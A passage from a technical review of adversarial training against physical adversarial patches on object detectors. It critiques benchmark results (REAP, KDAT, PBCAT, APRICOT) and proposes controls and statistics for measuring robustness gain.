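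The ASR can't measure this, because it counts only the signs that the detector found without the patch. On REAP-S, the trained DINO misses 6.1% of bare signs and 1.1% of signs with the smallest patch, and the ASR is 0.1%. So adding the patch hides almost none of the signs that DINO had found, and it lets DINO find about five in six of those it had missed.

Hingun and colleagues suggest that DINO has overfitted to some adversarial patches. On their conference poster, they describe the training as very effective but apparently overfitted to the attack. Overfitting would explain why familiar patterns stop doing harm, but it doesn't fully explain why they help, unless the detector has also learned to associate them with signs.

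That association could easily arise if nearly every sign in the training composites carried a patch and nothing else did, as seems to have happened with people when Chiang and colleagues trained their detector. The patch would then be a clue that a sign was there, regardless of the patch's position. PBCAT weakens this clue by leaving about half of the objects unpatched, but Hingun and colleagues don't report what share of the signs were unpatched in their training.

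Their tests with transferred patches on REAP-S fit this explanation. The trained DINO has an mAP of 65.7% on bare signs, 75.1% on signs with a universal patch made to defeat it, and 79.6% on signs with patches made to defeat the standard DINO. The patch seems to help most when it wasn't optimised against the detector being tested, which is expected if the attack has to overcome the benefit of the clue. The effect is weaker for the trained Faster R-CNN, which has an mAP of 66.0% on bare signs and 69.1% with patches optimised on the drawings.

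On the drawings, the smallest patch raises the trained DINO's FNR from 5.8% to 24.1%, and the pair of larger patches raises it to 52.9%. This counts against the idea that any patch is enough to suggest a sign, since patches should then help on the drawings too. A patch may suggest a sign only when it looks as it would on a real one, or the attack on the drawings may be strong enough to outweigh this effect. The pattern alone doesn't explain the difference between the drawings and the real signs, since patches optimised on the drawings succeed on only 0.4% of the real signs.

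Hingun and colleagues then enlarged the patch to 50 by 50 inches, enough to cover the whole face of any sign in REAP-S. Five of the six detectors failed on more than 99% of the signs, while the trained DINO failed on 66%. DINO got nearly all the small diamonds right and nearly all the large ones wrong, which suggests that it recognised the diamond shape and usually labelled it as small.

Hingun and colleagues conclude that the detector may rely heavily on a sign's shape, or that the attack may have missed a stronger patch. When they repeated the test with the 100 types, many of which share a shape, the ASR rose to 78%. A detector that identifies signs by shape would resist patches on the sign's face but would have trouble telling round signs apart.

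A control with plain grey or random-noise squares would help show whether the trained DINO has learned only particular adversarial patterns or treats any patch as a clue that a sign is present. The squares would go on the same signs as the adversarial patches, with the same size, position and relighting. If DINO has learned only particular patterns, it should miss about as many signs with the squares as without them, or slightly more because the squares cover part of the sign. If it treats any patch as a clue, it should miss fewer signs with the squares than without them.

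A second control would be to put both kinds of patch on walls, poles and the backs of signs, and count the false detections. Every patch in REAP's tests sits on a real sign, so the tests would not penalize a detector that reports a sign wherever there is a patch. On the road, an attacker could use patches to make such a detector report signs that don't exist.

If the detector is using the patch as a clue that a sign is present, retraining it with half of the signs bare and some patches on other surfaces should remove the unusual benefit. The robustness that remains would better measure what the training achieved.

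### Stronger and transferred attacks

The low ASRs surprised Hingun and colleagues, so they checked whether their attack was too weak by trying per-image patches and patches transferred from other detectors. If a defence only makes its gradients useless to the attacker, transferred patches often work better than patches optimised directly against it.

The table gives the ASR for a 10-by-10-inch patch on REAP-S. All the results are digital, and all three detectors are adversarially trained.

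| Source of the patch | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal, made for this detector | 5.1% | 17.7% | 0.1% |
| Per-image, made for this detector | 16.0% | 28.2% | 2.7% |
| Transferred from a standard detector | 3.2% | 13.5% | 0.0% |
| Transferred from other trained detectors | 7.0% | 7.9% | 0.1–0.2% |
| Optimised on synthetic signs | 2.7% | 12.2% | 0.4% |

YOLOF's 17.7% for a universal patch differs from the 12.7% in the main comparison but matches the result for RP2, the attack Eykholt and colleagues used for their printed stop signs. RP2 tries to make the detector mislabel the sign, whereas DPatch also attacks the bounding boxes. Adversarial training gives a similar gain against both, lowering RP2's success rate from 48.0% to 17.7% and DPatch's from 38.9% to 12.7%.

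As expected, per-image patches do the most harm to all three detectors. Patches transferred from another detector mostly do less harm than patches made directly for the detector under attack, so there is little sign that the detectors' gradients are useless to an attacker. Faster R-CNN is an exception, because patches made for the trained YOLOF beat it 7.0% of the time, compared with 5.1% for patches made for Faster R-CNN itself. The direct attack therefore didn't find the best universal patch, though the difference is small.

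Hingun and colleagues treat the per-image result as an upper limit on what any attacker could achieve, which for DINO would be about 3%. In theory, the best possible patch for each image does set that limit, but they ran the attack for only 100 steps, compared with 1,000 for most of the universal patches, because even that took about a week on one graphics processor. The trained classifier of Rao and colleagues withstood 100 attack steps far better than 1,000. A longer attack might have a smaller effect here, but 3% isn't a proven limit.

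Adding random colour changes and noise to the optimisation of the universal patches, to make them work in more conditions, hardly changed the results. The FNR of the trained YOLOF stayed between 22.5% and 23.6%, and that of the trained DINO between 1.2% and 1.4%.

Training against one attack also protected Faster R-CNN against the other. Across four combinations of attack and optimiser, the highest ASR was 5.1% after training with DPatch and 8.4% after training with RP2. DPatch was the more damaging attack in both cases. This is some evidence that the detector did not just memorise the attack it was trained on, although both attacks use patches of the same size and optimise them with gradients.

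Hingun and colleagues tentatively conclude that the trained detectors are robust on this benchmark, and they call for more research before anyone relies on the result. Elsewhere they make a stronger claim, suggesting that adversarial training may be sufficient against patch attacks in the real world. The results for the smallest patches support that claim better than the results for large patches, which still raise the trained YOLOF's FNR from 21.0% to 57.7% on the main benchmark.

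### The cost on clean photographs

In their conclusion, Hingun and colleagues put the cost of the training at about 5 points of mAP on clean images. Their main results show no such cost:

| mAP on REAP without patches | Standard | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 72.9% | 73.3% |
| YOLOF | 54.8% | 55.0% |
| DINO | 68.2% | 74.2% |

The 5 points may refer to different photographs, such as those in the training dataset, or to an earlier set of experiments. The paper also states that the smallest patch raises the FNR of the standard detectors on REAP-S by 8 to 12 points, but the accompanying results show rises of 23 to 32. The tables are probably more reliable, because their figures for individual groups of signs average to the same totals.

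DINO's six-point gain without any patch may not be due only to the adversarial patterns. The standard detectors were trained without data augmentation, the usual practice of randomly varying the training images, and Hingun and colleagues expect that adding it would improve both accuracy and robustness. Pasted patches also vary the images, so some of the benefit may come from seeing partly covered signs. Training a third detector with random non-adversarial patches would show how much of the benefit comes from this variation.

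### Fixed photographs and moving cars

Yuan and Zhang list REAP among the benchmarks built from real scenes in their 2026 work on patches in reconstructed scenes. They point out that fixed images limit how much a tester can vary the viewpoint or the camera's path while keeping the same patch in the same place. This matters for traffic signs because a car's camera captures each sign many times as the car approaches. An ASR of 5% over separate photographs could mean that the detector misses each patched sign in one frame out of twenty, which the car's software could easily correct using the other frames, or that it misses one patched sign in twenty in every frame until the car reaches the junction.

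## How to measure the gain

A sheet of paper stuck on a traffic sign makes the sign harder to recognise, whatever is printed on the paper. To measure how well adversarial training protects a detector, a tester has to separate the effect of the adversarial pattern from the effect of covering part of the sign.

### Harm and gain

The tester can do this by using two prints of the same size in the same place, an adversarial patch and a benign print, such as a square of random noise. If $A$ is the detector's accuracy, the harm done by the pattern is

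$$H = A_{\text{benign}} - A_{\text{adversarial}}.$$

The robustness gain is the harm to the standard detector minus the harm to the trained one:

$$G = H_{\text{standard}} - H_{\text{trained}}.$$

$A$ can be any measure on which higher is better, such as AP50 or the share of objects found. The table below uses the share of signs found, with invented numbers for a standard detector and three adversarially trained ones. Assuming that a patch never helps a detector find a sign, the attack success rate (ASR) can be calculated from the first and third columns.

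| Invented detector | No patch | Benign print | Adversarial print | Harm (points) | Gain (points) | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90% | 80% | 30% | 50 | – | 67% |
| Trained A | 88% | 86% | 66% | 20 | 30 | 25% |
| Trained B | 60% | 55% | 45% | 10 | 40 | 25% |
| Trained C | 98% | 96% | 48% | 48 | 2 | 51% |

Under attack, detector A finds 36 points more of the signs than the standard detector. It also finds 6 points more with the benign print, which suggests that it copes better with partly covered signs. Subtracting those 6 points leaves a gain of 30 points. Detector C finds 18 points more of the signs under attack than the standard detector, and its ASR is lower. But the adversarial pattern reduces its detection rate almost as much as the standard detector's, so nearly all of its improvement is unrelated to resisting attacks.

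Detectors A and B have the same ASR because each loses a quarter of the signs it found without a patch, but A still finds 66% of the signs under attack and B only 45%. B has the largest gain of the three partly because it misses 40% of unpatched signs, so it has fewer detections to lose. A study should therefore report the first three columns for every detector along with the gain.

The benign print can account for much of the damage. In digital tests by Woo and Lee, an undefended detector's mAP on cars seen from above was 56.2% without a patch, 20.0% with a random pattern on the roof and 6.0% with an optimised patch. The random pattern caused 36 of the 50 points lost. But it lowered the detector's objectness score by only 29% on average, compared with 73% for the optimised patch. Testers should choose the measure before they see the results, since the choice can change the conclusion.

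The effect of covering an object also varies from scene to scene. In the digital tests of *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), random patterns on car roofs lowered objectness by 29% in one scene and 51% in another. Each scene therefore needs its own control with a benign pattern.

Yuan and Zhang use a related figure, the attack gain, which is the failure rate with the patch minus the failure rate without it. The subtraction removes failures that a difficult view would have caused anyway, but the result still includes the effect of covering the object.

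No single benign print is a perfect control. White paper is brighter than most patches. Fine random noise blurs into plain grey at a distance, while an adversarial patch keeps its larger shapes. Cutting the adversarial patch into tiles and shuffling them would keep its colours and some of its contrast. Using several benign prints would show how much the result depends on the choice of control.

### A controlled test with a vase

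Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero (2020), in *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples*, ran a printed test with such a control. They placed a green vase behind a transparent sheet and stuck 2-inch prints on the sheet, with the camera 5 inches in front of it. They tested five distances between the vase and the sheet (from 1 to 20 inches), two positions of the vase relative to the patch, and two light bulbs, for a total of 20 conditions. They recorded 500 frames in each condition and ran YOLOv2, without adversarial training, on every frame.

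A print's score was the detection rate without it minus the rate with it, averaged over the 20 conditions. Three patches optimised to hide vases scored 0.536, 0.424 and 0.135. A plain white square scored 0.241, so it hid the vase better than the weakest patch did. Subtracting the white square's score from those of the patches leaves 0.295, 0.183 and −0.106.

The detector also failed in some conditions without any print. With the vase 1 inch from the sheet under the LED bulb, it missed the bare vase in all 500 frames but found it in all 500 when the white square was there. Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero note that their score can't be used to distinguish a poor patch from a poor baseline. A tester can avoid much of this problem by choosing conditions where the standard detector reliably finds the bare object.

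In that same condition, the detector made 955 detections in 500 frames with one patch, because it drew two boxes around the vase in nearly every frame. Testers should count the objects found, since counting boxes can make a patch appear to nearly double the detection rate.

### A patch for each detector

A patch optimised against the standard detector may fail on the adversarially trained one only because the two networks differ. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* gives an example from two detectors without adversarial training. In its digital tests, a patch made for YOLOv2 lowered that detector's AP from 92.2% with a random pattern to 25.0%, a drop of 67 points. The same patch lowered YOLOv5x's AP from 88.4% to 80.7%, a drop of 8 points. Someone who mistook YOLOv5x for the adversarially trained detector would therefore report a robustness gain of about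 60 points.

Each detector needs patches optimised against it, with the same number of steps, restarts and starting patterns. It is also useful to test every detector on the same printed patch, made for the standard detector or for a third one. This represents an attacker who can't access the defended model, and differences between prints can't affect the comparison.

*ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a defence for detecting cars from above, tests it against two kinds of attacker. One knows a publicly available detector but not the defence, while the other has the defended detector's weights. The second attacker can also remove the sigmoid, the function that maps the detector's output to a value between 0 and 1. The sigmoid is nearly flat where its value is close to 0 or 1, so a very confident detector can leave the attacker with almost no gradient even if it is easy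 to fool.

A useless defence can look strong against a weak attack. In digital tests by Zheng and colleagues, person AP50 under a natural-looking patch called GNAP was 73.5% both with and without the patch finder SAC. Reporting only the figure with SAC would suggest that it had protected the detector well. Against the stronger AdvPatch, SAC raised AP50 from 33.9% to 52.4%.

Before printing patches, a tester can check the attack digitally by increasing the number of steps until the harm stops growing. Patches made for the trained detector should also harm it at least as much as transferred ones do, or the measured gain will be too high. The measured gain also depends on whether the detector saw the test patches in training. *IPG* (2025), which proposes a way to generate varied training patches, reports separate results for patches used in training and for a fresh attack on the trained detector.

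### Training versions that separate the causes

A gain over the standard detector doesn't show which part of the training produced it. To find out, a study can train five versions of the same detector and compare them in pairs:

| Training | Compared with | What the difference shows |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | – | – |
| Composites with random patterns | Standard | The effect of seeing partly covered objects |
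| Simplified composites with adversarial patches | Composites with random patterns | The effect of the adversarial patterns |
| Realistic composites with adversarial patches | Simplified composites | The effect of matching the angle and light |
| Whole-image noise | Standard | The effect of adversarial training without patches |

All five versions should have the same starting backbone, photographs and number of weight updates. The first two kinds of composite should differ only in the pattern, so the random patterns need the same sizes and positions as the adversarial ones. In all the composites, about half of the objects should have no patch and some patches should be on the background, so that a patch doesn't reveal where an object is. If a defence combines patches with whole-image noise, as PBCAT does, testing it requires a sixth version with both.

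Strack, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks on Infrared Human Detection*, trained several of these versions of YOLOv5 to find people in infrared pictures. Their random patterns were black squares, noise and colour-inverted pieces of the picture. For the adversarial version, they made a new patch every 15 passes through the data and added it to a stored set. Some versions also had a "patch" class, as Ad-YOLO does. The table gives AP50 from their digital tests, with harm and gain calculated from it using the noise square as the benign control:

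| Training | No patch | Noise square | AdvPatch | Harm (points) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.0% | 64.4% | 20.7% | 43.7 | – |
| Random patterns | 91.9% | 84.1% | 50.9% | 33.2 | 10.5 |
| Adversarial patches | 92.6% | 87.4% | 81.3% | 6.1 | 37.6 |
| Random patterns, patch class | 93.6% | 80.8% | 79.0% | 1.8 | 41.9 |
| Adversarial patches, patch class | 94.0% | 81.6% | 76.4% | 5.2 | 38.5 |

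Training on random patterns raised AP50 by 30 points under attack, but also by 20 points with the noise square, so only about a third of the improvement counts as robustness gain. Training on adversarial patches gave a much larger gain, which suggests that the pattern matters. With a patch class, however, random patterns did as well as adversarial ones and took a fifth of the training time.

Two things could change this ranking. The random training patterns included noise squares, which may have raised the benign score of the versions trained on them and so reduced their calculated gain. The patch class may also have diverted the attack, as it seems to have done with Ad-YOLO.

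The ARMOR defence also trains on random patterns, but it blackens the background of the training photographs. Measuring the effect of the patterns alone requires a version of the defence that keeps the background.

### Photographing the prints

A photograph of a printed patch can be run through any number of detectors. Testing every detector on the same photographs means that a passing cloud or a crooked sticker affects them all equally. The test could go as follows:

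1. Print all the patches at the same size on the same printer and paper. The set includes patches made for each detector, common patches and several benign prints.
2. Mark one position on the object and mount every print there.
3. Set up a grid of conditions, such as three light levels, four distances and five viewing angles, which makes 60 combinations. Measure the light with a meter.
4. In each combination, photograph the bare object first and last, and the prints in random order in between. Then a gradual change in daylight won't favour one group of prints.
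5. Run every detector on all the photographs.

Each combination requires 27 photographs, of which 20 show adversarial prints, five show benign prints and two show the bare object. This makes 1,620 photographs in all.

Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero fixed the camera's focus, exposure and white balance, because automatic settings can change when a bright print enters the picture. But many cameras in use adjust these settings automatically, so a second series of tests with automatic settings would show whether the result still holds. Testing with a second camera is also worthwhile, because the effect of a patch can vary a lot between devices.

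### Screens and reconstructed scenes

Photographing real prints captures the combined effects of ink, paper, light and camera, but it is slow, and outdoor light is hard to repeat. Showing the patch on a screen makes tests easier to repeat. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley and colleagues fixed a flat screen in front of life-size cardboard cut-outs of six celebrities, in a laboratory with controlled lighting. They could change the patch without moving anything, and they used a black screen and random noise as controls. They filmed from 2 to 9 metres away, up to 45 degrees to either side and up to 20 degrees above and below.

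A screen gives off its own light, while paper reflects the light around it, so a patch on a screen stays bright in a dark room and doesn't take on the colour of a street lamp. Bagley and colleagues' rig also skips the printer, so they left out the printability penalty. Screens are therefore well suited to comparing many patches at different distances and angles, but the most important results, especially those that depend on lighting, need checking with prints.

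A reconstructed scene gives even more control over the viewpoint. Using Yuan and Zhang's method, a tester can render the patch from thousands of camera positions, including places on a road where taking photographs would be dangerous. The method covers flat patches in mostly static scenes, so it doesn't suit a patch on a moving person's shirt, and testers need to check its predictions against photographs of real prints.

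A tester needs a real lamp to learn how a defence performs under coloured light, because changing the light digitally is less reliable. Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024), in *Breaking the Illusion*, placed a printed patch in an indoor scene and lit it with a colour-changing lamp. They trained a small neural network to find the digital colour settings that best reproduced each photograph. In one example, an undefended YOLOv3 had an mAP of 0.40 under the real lamp but 0.14 in the digital copy, which made the patch look much more harmful than it was.

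### Counting patches instead of frames

Video quickly produces thousands of frames, but frames of the same patch tend to succeed or fail together. If each patch appears in $m$ frames and the outcomes of two frames of the same patch have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ frames carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones.

Zheng and colleagues took 540 frames of 30 printed patches, or 18 per patch if they divided them evenly. If the correlation between frames of the same patch is 0.5, the effective sample size is $540/(1+17\times0.5)\approx57$. If the detector finds the person in half of the frames, the 95% confidence interval is then 37% to 63%, compared with 46% to 54% if all 540 frames were independent.

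More frames of the same 30 patches would hardly help, because the effective sample size cannot exceed $30/0.5=60$. Photographing 60 patches nine times each also takes 540 frames but raises the effective sample size to 108.

The robustness gain is even less certain because it combines four accuracy figures. If each had a margin of 13 points and they varied independently, the gain would have a margin of 26 points, so a study could not distinguish a gain of 20 points from none. Testing both detectors on the same photographs reduces this margin because some of the variation affects both and cancels out. If both detectors are tested on the same patches, the tester can calculate the gain for each patch and base the interval on how much it varies between patches. This assumes that the patches come from separate optimisation runs.

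In the vase study, the 500 frames in each condition were nearly identical. For 53 of the 80 combinations of print and condition, the number of detections was either 0 or 500. If all the frames were independent, the 0.295 difference between the best patch and the white square would have a 95% interval of about 0.28 to 0.31. Treating each of the 20 conditions as a single observation widens it to about 0.09 to 0.50. Both intervals apply only to that patch and that vase. Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero, whose analyses of variance did not pair each patch with the white square, found no print's score significantly different from zero.

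Dividing the results by distance and angle leaves fewer trials for each combination. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) uses 20 trials per combination for 24 cm prints worn by people. Even if the trials are independent, 10 successes in 20 are compatible with a true success rate from 27% to 73%, and 20 in 20 with a rate as low as 83%. Such results can show a general trend, but small differences between neighbouring combinations could easily be due to chance.

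Training adds another source of variation, because repeating the same training procedure produces a different detector. Strack and colleagues trained each version five times. Under a simulated attack with warming and cooling pastes, the standard detector's AP50 averaged 36.2%, with a standard deviation of 13.8 points between runs. Comparing one standard detector with one adversarially trained detector could therefore show a difference of more than ten points by chance.

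### Clean accuracy, false detections and the step to print

A detector can show a gain even though it has become less accurate on ordinary photographs, as detector B does in the invented example. The bare photographs from the grid are too few and too alike to measure this loss, so each detector also needs a test on a large, varied set of photographs without patches.

The tester should also count false detections separately, and can do so by photographing the same prints on walls and empty ground. Lowering the confidence threshold also reduces misses, so the tester should set each detector's threshold to give the same number of false detections on clean photographs.

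The last figure compares the printed test with a digital one:

$$R=\frac{G_{\text{printed}}}{G_{\text{digital}}}.$$

To compare the digital and printed gains fairly, the tester pastes the same patches and benign patterns into the grid's photographs of the bare object, so that both tests cover the same scenes and viewpoints. If the ratio of printed gain to digital gain is near 1, the digital test predicted the printed gain well. The ratio is unstable and not very informative when the digital gain is close to zero.

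The ratio can be low because printing weakened the attack, even if the training works as well against prints as against digital patches. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), digital patches lowered the average confidence of object detectors from 0.97 to 0.66, a drop of 0.31, while printed patches lowered it only to 0.90, a drop of 0.07. If training halved both drops, its gain would be 0.155 in the digital test and 0.035 in print, a ratio of 0.23.

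The share of harm that training prevents, $1-H_{\text{trained}}/H_{\text{standard}}$, distinguishes the two explanations. If the share is about the same in both tests, the low ratio comes from weaker printed attacks. If it is much smaller for printed patches, the protection has not carried over to them.

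## Tests with printed patches

No study discussed here reports robustness gains against both printed and digital patches for a detector trained on composites, so the ratio between the two gains is unknown. A few studies tested such a detector on real prints but did not count how often it succeeded. The studies that did count successes used other training images or gave the network a different task. Yerushalmi Levi, Grolman and colleagues (2025), in *KDAT*, trained a detector on photographs of printed patches, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, tested printed clothing on a detector trained on faint noise.

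| Printed test | Training images | Prints optimised against | What the study counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues (Ad-YOLO) | Composites | Earlier models | Nothing (example pictures from two scenes) |
| Li and colleagues (PBCAT) | Composites with faint noise | Other detectors | Nothing (four videos, people found in "most frames") |
| Zhang, Hu and colleagues | Faint noise | The standard and the trained detector | Frames in which the detector missed the person |
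| Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues (KDAT) | Photographs of prints | The standard detector | mAP on about 20 photographs with patches |
| Braunegg and colleagues (APRICOT) | Composites | Other detectors | Patches found in 873 photographs |

### Ad-YOLO's pictures and PBCAT's videos

Ji and colleagues placed printed patches on people's chests in two scenes and published four pairs of pictures. In these, YOLOv2 misses the person wearing the patch, while Ad-YOLO finds both the person and the patch. The patches came from the 40 held out of training, which were made against the four earlier models, so none was optimised against Ad-YOLO. Ji and colleagues don't report how many photographs they took, how often each detector succeeded, or how either detector performed on a benign print. The pictures show that a detector trained on composites can withstand a real print, but not how reliably.

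Li and colleagues tested PBCAT on four videos supplied by the creators of AdvTexture and AdvCaT, which show people wearing both types of adversarial clothing indoors and outdoors. They report that the standard Faster R-CNN often fails to detect the wearers, while the PBCAT version detects them in most frames. They give no counts for either detector, so the size of the improvement is unknown. They also compared PBCAT only with the standard detector. A detector trained on noise alone might have done as well, so the test doesn't show whether training on composited patches helped.

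The clothing apparently dates from the original attack studies of 2022 and 2023, before PBCAT existed, so its patterns were made to fool other detectors. Digital tests suggest that such patterns are much easier to withstand than ones made for the detector being tested. The FCOS detector trained with PBCAT had an AP50 of 58.0% against a patch made for it and about 80% against one made for the trained Faster R-CNN.

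Chiang and colleagues' street test of their masking network also lacks a success rate.

### Clothing made against the trained detector

Zhang, Hu and colleagues measured how much the attacker's choice of target detector matters. They optimised the pattern on a rendered person's shirt and trousers pixel by pixel, shifting it slightly at random as they did so, which made it less sensitive to imprecise tailoring and different body shapes. They then printed the patterns on cloth and had the cloth made into clothes. Two actors wore each set and turned in a circle in front of the camera.

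A detector was counted as missing the person in a frame if it drew no "person" box with both confidence and overlap above 0.5. Zhang, Hu and colleagues call the share of missed frames the attack success rate (ASR), but it is a false negative rate (FNR) because it is calculated over all frames. All the published percentages are multiples of 1/128, so each set of clothes probably appeared in 128 frames.

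The trained detector here is a Faster R-CNN trained on whole-image noise, apparently the same released model that Li and colleagues compared with PBCAT. The pattern in the last row of the table was optimised jointly against this detector, the standard detector and a third one protected by FNC, a defence that limits unusually strong signals inside the network.

| Clothing optimised against | Printed FNR, standard | Printed FNR, noise-trained | Digital AP50, standard | Digital AP50, noise-trained |
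|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard detector | 96.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% | 62.7% |
| Noise-trained detector | 68.0% | 76.6% | 4.4% | 6.0% |
| All three | 96.1% | 64.8% | 0.2% | 11.1% |

Adversarial training lowered the FNR by 91 points when the actors wore clothing made for the standard detector. When each detector was tested on clothing made for that detector, the difference was less than 20 points, and the adversarially trained detector missed the person in three frames out of four. Neither difference is strictly a robustness gain, because the actors did not wear printed clothes with a benign pattern as a control.

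The sample is small, with two actors and one set of clothes for each target, and neighbouring frames of a turning person are alike. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain a change from 5.5% to 76.6%, especially since the digital results show the same pattern.

This experiment shows that success against a transferred print is weak evidence that a detector would resist an attacker who has the defended model. The demonstrations of Ad-YOLO and PBCAT both used transferred prints. The experiment doesn't show that PBCAT would fail, because its detector had not been trained on patches.

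The experiment also gives some reason to doubt that PBCAT's digital tests were hard. The noise-trained detector scored over 30% against both clothing textures in Li and colleagues' tests, but only 6.0% in this experiment. Those textures had to repeat a tile or look like camouflage, whereas the attack used here can change every pixel of the clothing separately. Li and colleagues do not report testing PBCAT against this attack.

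### KDAT and the Superstore photographs

KDAT combines adversarial training with knowledge distillation, in which one network, the student, learns to imitate another, the teacher. Ordinary adversarial training gives the detector only the correct boxes and labels for a patched photograph. KDAT also gives it the outputs and internal signals that an undisturbed detector produces for the same scene. The training goes as follows:

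1. The program makes two copies of a finished detector. The teacher's weights stay fixed and the student's weights change.
2. The teacher receives a clean photograph. The student receives the same photograph and several versions of it with patches.
3. The program compares the two networks' signals and adjusts the student to bring them closer together.
4. If the student has become better than the teacher on the clean photograph, the program uses the student's own clean signals as the target.

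The total loss is a weighted sum of four parts:

$$L=\alpha_1L_{\text{OD}}+\alpha_2L_{\text{FM}}+\alpha_3L_{\text{CLS}}+\alpha_4L_{\text{FA}}.$$

$L_{\text{OD}}$ is the usual detection loss, computed from the correct boxes and labels. The other three compare the student with the teacher: $L_{\text{FM}}$ compares their feature maps, $L_{\text{CLS}}$ their class probabilities for matching areas of the picture, and $L_{\text{FA}}$ a signal that depends on the type of detector, such as the objectness score in Faster R-CNN. Each comparison has roughly the form

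$$B\,\lVert F_S(x)-F_T(x)\rVert+\frac{A}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\lVert F_S(x'_j)-F_T(x)\rVert,$$

where $F_S$ and $F_T$ are the student's and teacher's signals, $x$ is the clean photograph and $x'_1,\dots,x'_n$ are its patched versions. The weights $B$ and $A$ balance accuracy on clean photographs against robustness. For the feature maps, the teacher's target in the second term comes from a copy of the photograph with the patch blacked out. The student then learns to ignore the patch, since it can't know what lies behind it.

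Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues tested KDAT with printed patches on Superstore, a set of photographs of retail products. The training set includes 80 photographs with printed patches but none of the same scenes without them, so the researchers blacked out each patch and gave the result to the teacher as the clean version. Because the student learned from photographs of real printed patches, the test can't show whether training on composites protects against them.

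The table gives mAP at an overlap of 0.5 for Faster R-CNN. ObjectSeeker, included for comparison, runs the detector on many partly masked copies of each photograph and combines the results.

| Defence | Photographs without patches | Photographs with printed patches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9% | 56.8% |
| Adversarial training | 94.6% | 31.3% |
| Ad-YOLO's patch class | 92.7% | 53.7% |
| ObjectSeeker | 98.7% | 68.1% |
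| KDAT | 95.6% | 78.8% |

On photographs with patches, KDAT scores 78.8% and the undefended detector scores 56.8%. This 22-point difference is the paper's headline improvement. Both detectors score lower on these photographs than on photographs without patches, KDAT by 16.8 points and the undefended detector by 40.1 points. The two sets of photographs are not matched, so different scenes may account for part of both drops.

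The prints came from a DPatch attack on the standard Faster R-CNN and were not optimised against KDAT. Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues attacked KDAT directly in a digital test, increasing the number of optimisation steps until each patch succeeded. Successful attacks took an average of 351 steps against KDAT, compared with 325 against the standard Faster R-CNN. An attacker with access to KDAT's weights therefore needs only about 8% more computation, and the 78.8% figure probably wouldn't hold for a print made that way.

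The sample is also very small. Superstore's test set has 30 photographs with patches, and Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues used a third of it to choose settings. If the patched photographs were divided in the same proportion, about 20 remained, and the 22-point improvement could come from four or five of them. The test did not include a benign print for comparison, so some of the improvement may come from the detector getting better at recognising partly covered products.

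Ordinary adversarial training did much worse than no defence against printed patches, but this may reflect a weak version of the method rather than the approach in general. Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues gave each competing defence only 80 photographs with patches and 80 without. They describe the baseline as training with a standard gradient attack, but that description doesn't specify how much it learned from newly pasted patches and how much from the photographs of prints. The baseline also did poorly in their digital tests on INRIA, where it lowered mAP on clean photographs from 95.1% to 84.0%.

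KDAT did train on composites for that INRIA test, using 200 photographs and three natural-looking patches. It was then tested on four patches by Thys and colleagues that were not used in training. Against these, the undefended detector's mAP ranged from 42.7% to 64.2%, and KDAT's from 66.5% to 89.5%. The paper calls the patches "printable" because the attack penalizes colors that are hard to print and patterns that are not smooth, but in this test they were pasted in digitally.

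### Finding the patch instead of the object

APRICOT provides a larger test of whether training on composites prepares a network for printed patches. Braunegg and colleagues pasted adversarial patches into COCO's training photographs at random positions, sizes and angles. They trained a Faster R-CNN on these simplified composites to detect the patches themselves. They tested it on 873 of APRICOT's 1,011 photographs and kept the rest for development. The 873 test photographs show 54 of the 60 printed patches.

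One version of the detector learned to find both patches and COCO's ordinary objects, and another learned to find only patches. The control repeated the training with squares and other shapes filled with random noise. The table gives results for the printed patches at an overlap of 0.5. Recall here is the share of patches that the detector boxed, with up to 100 boxes allowed per photograph.

| Training | AP50 for patches | Recall |
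|---|---|---|
| Adversarial patches and ordinary objects | 94.3% | 98.1% |
| Random noise and ordinary objects | 93.6% | 97.9% |
| Adversarial patches alone | 73.9% | 88.5% |
| Random noise alone | 47.8% | 74.2% |

The best version missed about 17 of the 873 patches, although it had never trained on a photograph of a print. Its boxes were less precise than one might expect from so few misses, since its average precision fell to 68.6% when averaged over overlap thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95.

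The version trained on random noise and ordinary objects missed only about two more patches, so the detector hardly needed to learn the adversarial patterns. It could find a brightly coloured, highly textured shape that didn't look like any ordinary object, which is still easy to recognise after printing. Braunegg and colleagues found that the detector's most confident false detections were mostly colourful, highly textured objects.

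A patch finder succeeds when it draws a box around the printed patch, even if the detector misses the person wearing it. Detecting the person is a different task, because the patch covers part of the person and its pattern suppresses the signals that the detector would use to find the rest. APRICOT can't measure success at this task, because its patches create false objects instead of hiding real ones, and its photographs have no labels for ordinary objects.

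A patch finder can help if a program then removes the patch, but finding patches accurately doesn't guarantee good protection. In digital tests by Zheng and colleagues, NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but NutNet had the lowest attack success rate despite being only average at locating them. Zheng and colleagues also ran their patch finders, including a version of Ad-YOLO, on 540 frames of printed patches, but that trial also tested patch removal.

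The printed patches in APRICOT were made to attack other detectors, so this test also used transferred patches. Braunegg and colleagues expect that an attacker with access to the patch finder could evade it, or make patches with colours and textures more like those of natural scenes.

### Whether digital tests are enough

Li and colleagues rely mainly on digital tests because printing usually weakens an attack. If $D_i$ is the damage that attack $i$ does to the trained detector when pasted into a photograph, and $P_i$ is the damage it does when printed, the argument is

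$$P_i\le D_i\ \text{ for every attack } i\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \max_i P_i\le\max_i D_i.$$

The logic is valid, but it requires that printing never strengthens an attack on the trained detector and that the digital test includes the attacks a real attacker might print.

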